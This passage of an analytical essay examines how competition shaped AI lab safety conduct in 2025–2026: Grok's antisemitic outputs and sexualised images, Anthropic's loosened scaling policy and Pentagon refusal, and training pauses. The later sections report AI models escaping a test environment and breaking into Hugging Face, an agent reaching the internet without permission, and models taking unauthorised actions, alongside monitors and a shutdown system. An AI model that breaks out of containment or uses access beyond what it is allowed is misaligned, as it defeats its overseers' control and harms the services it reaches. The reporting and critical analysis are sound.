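In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced". The software developer Simon Willison thought the most likely cause was Grok's prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The prompt instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Ian Bicking replied that a change of prompt was too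 convenient an explanation, because the same change would not push other models into racism. If he is right, the fault lay in how xAI had trained Grok.

These instructions are also good evidence that xAI made Grok less restricted than other chatbots because it thought ordinary caution made a chatbot timid and too trusting of the press. There is a reasonable case for this view, since a model that refuses to state a well-supported but unpopular fact is less honest and less useful. But the instruction was defensible because it required claims to be well substantiated, and Grok's praise of Hitler was not. A few tests with hostile questions would probably have revealed this failure.

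That same month, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the company had committed to being transparent about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Soon after the release, when Grok 4 was asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. It also looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own, because it reasoned that a model made by xAI should agree with the company. xAI explained both faults, changed the prompt and published the changes.

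Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that he had hesitated to criticise a competitor but that "it's not about competition", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He objected that Grok had no system card and that xAI had published nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

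An article published by The Vanguard USA paired Barak's criticism with an account of OpenAI by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left the company. French-Owen wrote that many people there worked on safety, addressing threats such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm, but that "most of the work which is done isn't published". He thought OpenAI should publish more. He also described an intense race to AGI between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a coding product that a small OpenAI team had built in seven weeks.

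This weakens any suggestion that OpenAI was fully open, but it hardly answers Barak. A lab can leave most of its safety research unpublished and still report the risks of the model it is selling. OpenAI and Google had both released models before their system cards were ready, but this was a lesser version of the same fault because customers could eventually read those cards. Grok 4's card had not appeared when Nolan wrote.

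Haste also doesn't explain the missing card well. If Hendrycks is right that xAI had run the tests, a small team could have written up the results in perhaps a few days, and xAI could have published them after the launch, as its competitors did. If xAI had run few tests, haste might explain why, but then the company had another reason to publish nothing.

xAI later published a Risk Management Framework, its version of a safety framework, and its first model card. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged that both documents were overdue but argued that the framework would reduce risk very little and suggested that xAI was not thinking seriously about catastrophes. In the discussion of the post, one participant objected to treating a model's tendency to lie under pressure as a measure of misalignment, because the two have almost nothing to do with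 each other. A lab that relied on such a test could meet its own standard and learn little about whether it could control the model.

### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 Grok's image tools, including one for editing photographs, became available to all users. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and it posted the results on X. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

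NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* reported that on January 5, 2026, a European Commission spokesman called the output illegal and appalling, and that Paris prosecutors had widened an existing inquiry into X to cover it. xAI said it was working on a fix. X first restricted the feature on January 8, eight days after the flood of images began. The company took further steps that month, but the Commission judged them insufficient, and a spokesman said X had to eliminate such images completely rather than just limit them, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026).

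The Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's turnover. The UK, Malaysia and Indonesia had also begun investigations or taken action. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent it a report before deploying them. The answer would show a lot about how the company treats ethical objections, because without an assessment nobody inside had a proper occasion to object, and if an assessment did predict the abuse, somebody decided to launch anyway.

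On December 3, 2026, Vergnolle still described the investigation as a crucial test of the law. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week, and she asked whether Europe needed more rules or only had to enforce its existing ones.

In November Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode", built to produce nudity, to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he wrote (quoted in Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

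SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that explicit images of minors, or of real people who have not consented, have no place in Grok or on X. It blamed "bad actors" who had misused the tool and said it had promptly tightened its protections. The users who made these images are responsible for them, but they needed only a photograph and a short request, and eight days is a long time to leave such a tool running. The company's defence is less convincing because it advertised a mode for nudity and could have expected users to try it on photographs of real people.

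### How much being behind explains

Jones may be right about xAI's motive. A chatbot with fewer limits can attract users whose requests better models refuse, and the image generator Stable Diffusion gained users this way. xAI was also losing a lot of money and badly needed customers. But the states have not proved their allegation, and Musk might have wanted a permissive chatbot even if Grok had led the market.

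Meta was not short of money, yet it reportedly hurried Muse out, so a need for capital cannot be the general reason why trailing companies rush. Leading companies can also rush. OpenAI was ahead of Google when it hurried GPT-4o out before Google's conference, and a company with a small lead has nearly as much reason to hurry as the one behind it.

Even so, xAI published less about Grok 4's risks than the leading labs did about their best models, and the image tool's faults were unusually easy to foresee. Being behind its competitors does not fully explain xAI's conduct, because Anthropic also trailed OpenAI for years, with fewer users and no advertising business to support it, and still published safety reports on its models.

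## Anthropic in 2026, one promise loosened and one kept

Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab, which makes it the hardest test of the claim that competition weakens ethics. On February 24, 2026, it removed from its safety policy an implied promise to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough, citing competition as the main reason. On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic refused and lost the Pentagon's business.

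Hegseth's deadline did not cause the policy change, despite the suspicious timing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, as he explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

### The old wording and the new

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar safety frameworks. The policy originally used if-then rules. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help a science graduate make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a stricter tier of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, before going further. The table compares the last version of that scheme, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), with its replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

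| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | Anthropic will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels | Anthropic will publish its reasons for thinking that its models' benefits justify their risks |
| Stopping or delaying | Anthropic pauses training if a new model matches one that needs stronger security and that security is not ready | Anthropic delays if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
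| Models already in use | Anthropic adds interim protections or, if those are not enough, withdraws the model | Anthropic keeps at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons |
| A rival that goes ahead with weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic has no general duty to delay in the first place |
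| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Anthropic needs security against theft by states, at minimum, and expects to need a written case that it has controlled the risks | Anthropic runs ambitious security projects, keeps records of its AI development and has an outsider review its risk reports; security against states becomes a recommendation for the whole industry |

Anthropic's obligations under version 3.0 depend on whether it leads its rivals. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as, roughly, one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment for as long as that takes, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

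Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months of safety work. Under the old policy, it would have stopped for nine months, but under the new one it would delay for less than six and then resume development before finishing the work. The new policy in effect adopts the equilibrium that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts when everyone's capabilities are public, in which the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows.

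The other situation that calls for a delay is when Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. This resembles the stag hunt, in which each hunter cooperates only if the others do, because a single competitor that cannot show this releases Anthropic from the commitment. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay.

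### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one stops while the others continue, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic was unusually open about weakening a safety rule because of its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

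In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that some of its original hopes had failed. It had expected governments and other labs to act once a model crossed a danger threshold, but nobody could tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. More powerful models were available before longer trials ended. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. One company might also have been unable to reach some of the higher safety levels alone. RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting a model's weights against theft as "currently not possible".

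Karnofsky's own argument is about honesty. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

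This is a remarkable admission from a company insider, and it supports the critics' case as much as his own. A rule that makes a finding ruinous does give people a reason to avoid looking for it. But Anthropic could have addressed that by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Removing the penalty makes it easier to report a danger honestly, but it also weakens the response to that report.

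The old policy had worked at the lower level. Karnofsky believes that without something very like it, Anthropic would never have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, because the policy required such protection. Many departments had to cooperate to run them, including some that had other priorities and customers who complained about false alarms. Because of the written policy, Anthropic accepted this extra work and these complaints for the sake of safety in the middle of a race. It activated the stricter tier in May 2025 without proof that the danger was real.

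Karnofsky concluded that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. The new policy replaces the threat of a pause with a public list of such goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic does not treat as binding. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this on October 6, nearly three months early. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view, although Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result.

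### Whether it was a promise

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. Some of the statements that gave that impression are embarrassing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reprints an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it.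 Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he added that they had contrasted it with vaguer assurances and told him to hold Anthropic to it.

Ruben Bloom, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, sees a pattern in what Anthropic employees have told him. In 2022, they told him not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they told him to rely on the scaling policy.

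Anthropic's best defence is a footnote in version 2.2 of its policy, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that this made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle. In the 2023 version, the exception had applied only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic made it much broader in 2024.

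But they also identify what changed. The old policy started with a high level of protection that Anthropic could lower if others were careless, while the new one starts with a lower level that Anthropic will raise if others do the same or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. The old footnote allowed less protection only if someone else was passing the threshold or about to. Anthropic may now pass it first, as long as a competitor is not far behind. The critics are right that this breaks a promise, even though the footnote allowed exceptions.

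Williams and Freund still came to like the new policy more than they had at first. If Anthropic was never going to pause, they prefer that it say so. Keeping the old wording and then invoking the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added very little risk, even when it added a lot. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They also point out that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation, the usual solution.

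In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever gives up something important to make a long pause.

### Clauses that depend on a rival

OpenAI adopted its own exception in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, six months after Anthropic widened its footnote. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

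On paper, OpenAI's rule is stricter than either of Anthropic's versions. A rival's upcoming release was enough to trigger the exception in Anthropic's footnote, but it is not enough for OpenAI. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the company it is responding to, a limit Anthropic's footnote did not contain. Since February 2026, Anthropic has hardly needed an exception, because competition is part of its ordinary rule.

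The floor is weak, though, because it depends on the most careless rival. A lab with excellent safeguards could drop most of them and still be slightly better than a company with almost none. The test of added risk has a similar flaw. Suppose the first badly protected model creates a 5% chance of a disaster and each later one adds a percentage point. The second, third and fourth companies can each truthfully say they are adding little, but together they raise the risk from 5% to 8%.

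*AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, judged that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a robust commitment not to release a model it considers highly dangerous. It blamed growing profit incentives for a general weakening of such commitments. Anthropic's explanation of its own change is more specific and fits better, since the company would have lost its place in the race as well as profits if it had paused. Investors would have disliked both losses, so the two motives are hard to separate. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing in June, four months after the rewrite.

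### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The new wording became relevant within nine months. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for dramatically faster research at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In a share-sale document of November 2, 2026, the company warned that it might be approaching this threshold. By November 10 it had revised the document to say that investors should consider the threshold already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

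Between those dates, the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and thought that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's estimate and the threshold use different baseline years, so the estimate does not strictly prove that Anthropic crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers go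 faster.

Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to have security good enough to stop state-level thieves. If Karnofsky is right that it could not have had this in time, the company would have had to either pause or invoke the footnote, admit publicly how dangerous AI had become and lobby for regulation. Under the current rules, the threshold requires better monitoring, security research and outside review of its risk reports, but probably no delay. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors. OpenAI says that it has trained stronger models than it has released, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparable model. It is just as unlikely to have strong evidence that every rival is careful.

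Karnofsky doubts that invoking the footnote would have alarmed anyone. He expects that people would have thought the company was raising a false alarm, and that other labs would have learned that they could drop their commitments without consequences. He may be right, but what Anthropic did instead was also a weak warning, since it announced that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds by revising a document for investors.

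### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic kept its other commitment, a usage policy that barred customers from using its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It wanted the Pentagon to accept both limits. When the company refused to drop them, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

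The Center for AI Safety noted that no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced a sanction equivalent to the designation. Several federal agencies ban the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the government had not designated it a supply-chain risk.

The contract was a small loss. The Pentagon had capped it at $200 million when it announced the deal in 2025, less than 1% of the $30 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic reached in 2026. The designation was potentially far more expensive, because companies that sell to the military might also stop buying Claude, and Anthropic could not have known in February how much that would cost.

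Consumers rewarded the company by downloading Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days. Some of that growth may have come from Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, after which daily downloads had already more than tripled by mid-February. Consumer downloads also do little to compensate a company that earns much of its money from businesses.

Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the government's parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according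 to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

If the September ruling survives, AI companies that want military work will have a good reason to give up any means of enforcing their own limits on use. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon is allowed to treat a supplier as dangerous because the supplier could enforce such limits. Google reportedly gave up that ability in April, when it signed a contract with no right of veto.

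### What a refusal achieves when a rival signs

A company's refusal does not keep AI out of surveillance or weapons if a competitor steps in a few hours later. If OpenAI's models are about as good as Anthropic's, the Pentagon lost very little. Axios cited the episode as an example of competition undermining restraint, because another company is likely to do what the first one won't.

The refusal may still have affected the terms other companies accepted. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. According to Alexander Turner, Google's contract two months later also included versions of both of Anthropic's limits, though Google cannot enforce them. Google might have asked for that language even if Anthropic had not refused.

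Anthropic arguably should have signed, by the logic of its new scaling policy. It had just explained that one company's restraint can make the world less safe when less careful companies take its place. If Anthropic had kept working with the Pentagon, it could have argued against particular uses and watched how officers used its models, but it gave up that position to a competitor.

Two differences make the decisions easier to reconcile. First, a pause of several years could have ended Anthropic's role as a leading lab, but the company could survive without military customers. Second, stopping a dangerous line of research is worthwhile mainly if it lowers the total risk, which depends on what rivals do, whereas refusing to help with mass surveillance can be right even if somebody else helps, just as a doctor can be right to refuse to take part in an execution that will happen anyway.

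Mowshowitz, who harshly criticized the scaling policy, gave Anthropic credit for the refusal. He now puts more hope in a lab that takes a stand on a current issue than in one that promises to take a stand later. The events of that week support him, since Anthropic kept a commitment when it faced the consequences of doing so but loosened a far larger one whose consequences were still in the future.

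National rivalry and government power explain the Pentagon's demand better than the race to AGI does. Competition between labs mattered afterwards, because it gave the government a replacement and so let it punish the company that had refused without losing much.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour by competing with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which mostly proposes laws to control the pace of AI, calls this the "Race to the Top". He argues that other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. He also argues that talented people prefer to work for a responsible company, and some customers prefer to buy from one, so rivals have to match its practices. In his view, publishing detailed accounts of the risks also helps the public to supervise the whole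 industry. Amodei concludes that the overall risk can be lower with Anthropic than without it.

Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI researchers are scarce and expensive, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so nobody else can check it.

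The spread of safety frameworks is easier to verify. Anthropic published first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Some companies also copied Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons. The frameworks later influenced laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for AI. The other labs might have written such policies anyway, because governments were asking for them.

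However, the precautions that rivals copied demanded little of them. A framework takes a few people's time, and a classifier annoys some customers. Karnofsky doubts that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly by itself, and he never considered a voluntary pause one of the policy's main purposes. Competition for staff and customers seems able to spread precautions that leave a company's position in the race more or less intact, but it has not spread those that would make a company lose its place. Companies can also copy a rival's weakening of its precautions, as Williams and Freund fear they will after Anthropic's change.

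Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the labs had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He blames them for stalling regulation instead. He thinks every lab gave in to its incentives, and that Anthropic is only the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. Laws in California and New York weaken the charge somewhat, since they made part of the voluntary system compulsory, but what they require is that companies publish frameworks, which is again the easy part.

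Amodei admits "a real tension" in his strategy. A company has more influence on the others when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Anthropic's effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how much its example lowers the risk and how much its presence raises it by speeding up the race. Suppose the risk would be 20% without Anthropic, and its example lowers this by a quarter, to 15%. If the faster race then raises the risk by a third, it returns to 20% and Anthropic has made no net difference. Nobody knows the size of either effect, but the METR findings show that the acceleration is now large inside Anthropic itself, where progress has roughly doubled in speed.

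The economic models of the race also disagree about how much harm a careful new company does. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, another competitor for the same resources raises total spending on speed, however good its intentions. In Polborn's earlier model, the most reckless company creates the danger, so adding a careful one does much less harm. Amodei's strategy makes sense under the earlier model but is hard to defend under the other.

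### Those who left and one who stayed

Anthropic's staff are best placed to see whether the race to the top works. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned in February 2026, two weeks before the policy change. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, within himself and within the organisation. The letter did not identify a decision he objected to, so it is weak evidence about any particular release.

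Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, summarised the charge against Anthropic in the same way.

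In Coxon's account, Anthropic does not treat ethics with contempt but is still dangerous. Any lab can use Anthropic's reasoning. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three will conclude that they must win, and at least two will be wrong about being the most careful. Tan found similar arguments in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Judging by what each has published about its models, Anthropic has better grounds for this belief than xAI, but being more careful than its rivals would not make its own models safe.

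Two senior employees who had stayed supported much of the resignation letter, which on its own is one person's view, and people who leave tend to be unhappier than those who stay. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI and was speaking for himself, wrote that concern increases with seniority. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". His account, from inside the industry, is close to the equilibrium the economists describe.

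The other was Hubinger, now Anthropic's alignment science lead. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. He could write this publicly and keep his job, which counts in Anthropic's favour, especially compared with OpenAI's old agreements never to criticise the company. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use such agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

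Hubinger once expected the scaling policies to deal with this situation. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he described a future in which a lab whose models might be able to take over would have to show that it understood them well enough to trust them. If it could not, it would have to stop scaling and move its researchers on to the problem. Anthropic's models may not be at that point yet. If they reach it before anyone has solved the problem, the company's current policy would let it continue unless it was well ahead of its rivals or all of them had already made their models safe.

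## The pauses of 2026 and the calls to slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in the second half of 2026, although neither had a policy that would reliably make it stop. These pauses are the best evidence against the claim that AI labs always put speed first. The strength of that evidence depends on what the companies stopped, what they continued and what they lost by pausing.

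### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced this pause on August 18, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that time.

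By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Its Preparedness Framework called for such precautions, so the company was partly following a rule it had written before knowing what it would have to give up. This is a rare case of a frontier lab stopping work because of a voluntary safety framework, although OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework.

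OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident in its own post as one of two developments behind the changes.

Smaller training runs, other research and all work on customer products continued. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than OpenAI's average daily revenue in 2025, so the delay probably hurt the company more than the expense.

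OpenAI released Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the pause, and so many people used it that the company ran short of chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan by September 11. At a staff meeting around the same time, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause that rival labs would join.

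### Anthropic's summer pauses

A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after all.

Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions in several security tests. In response, the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this work had resumed by September. The September disclosure doesn't strictly contradict the August argument, which was about halting whole models rather than parts of their training,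 but readers of that argument would not have expected these pauses.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before resuming. This is the clearest case of either company delaying product work for safety. The transfers began in April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

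### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all research use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concluded that the August improvements had not been enough.

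Part of the failure was human. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause any suspicious run unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This time the monitor raised the alarm within about 15 minutes, but the team was confused about whether to stop, according to 罗's (2026) *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Beijing News. The automatic shutdown did not work either. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

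Training resumed on October 1, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop any research model within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request to the frontier research models until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and release in a November 18 statement, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These safeguards remove the hesitation that caused a delay of two and a half hours in September, at least once a person has decided to stop a model or a monitor has triggered a stop.

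The second pause covered more work than the first and came at a worse moment. On September 22, two days after the incident, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on September 28 OpenAI also held back its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Altman had already announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because too much safety work remained.

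But OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale throughout the pause. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen had called on September 12 for the model's removal if OpenAI could not guarantee its safety. The chip shortage may also have limited the harm to OpenAI's business, since a company that turns subscribers away can use some of its idle training chips to serve customers. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure.

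### Anthropic's delay before its next model

On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

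Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

A six-week pause is significant because, as Amodei pointed out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before, a six-week pause now means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week pause did a year or two ago.

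The harshest review came from techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, which calls the delay "a pause you cannot see". Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic had also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, so the delay held up nothing its customers were waiting for that quarter. Even this critic believes the company delayed something, because Anthropic's share-sale document of October 26 disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

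That document is good evidence that Anthropic had not invented the delay for an essay five weeks later. It doesn't show how much of the delay was for safety, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway.

### From the staff letter to the November proposals

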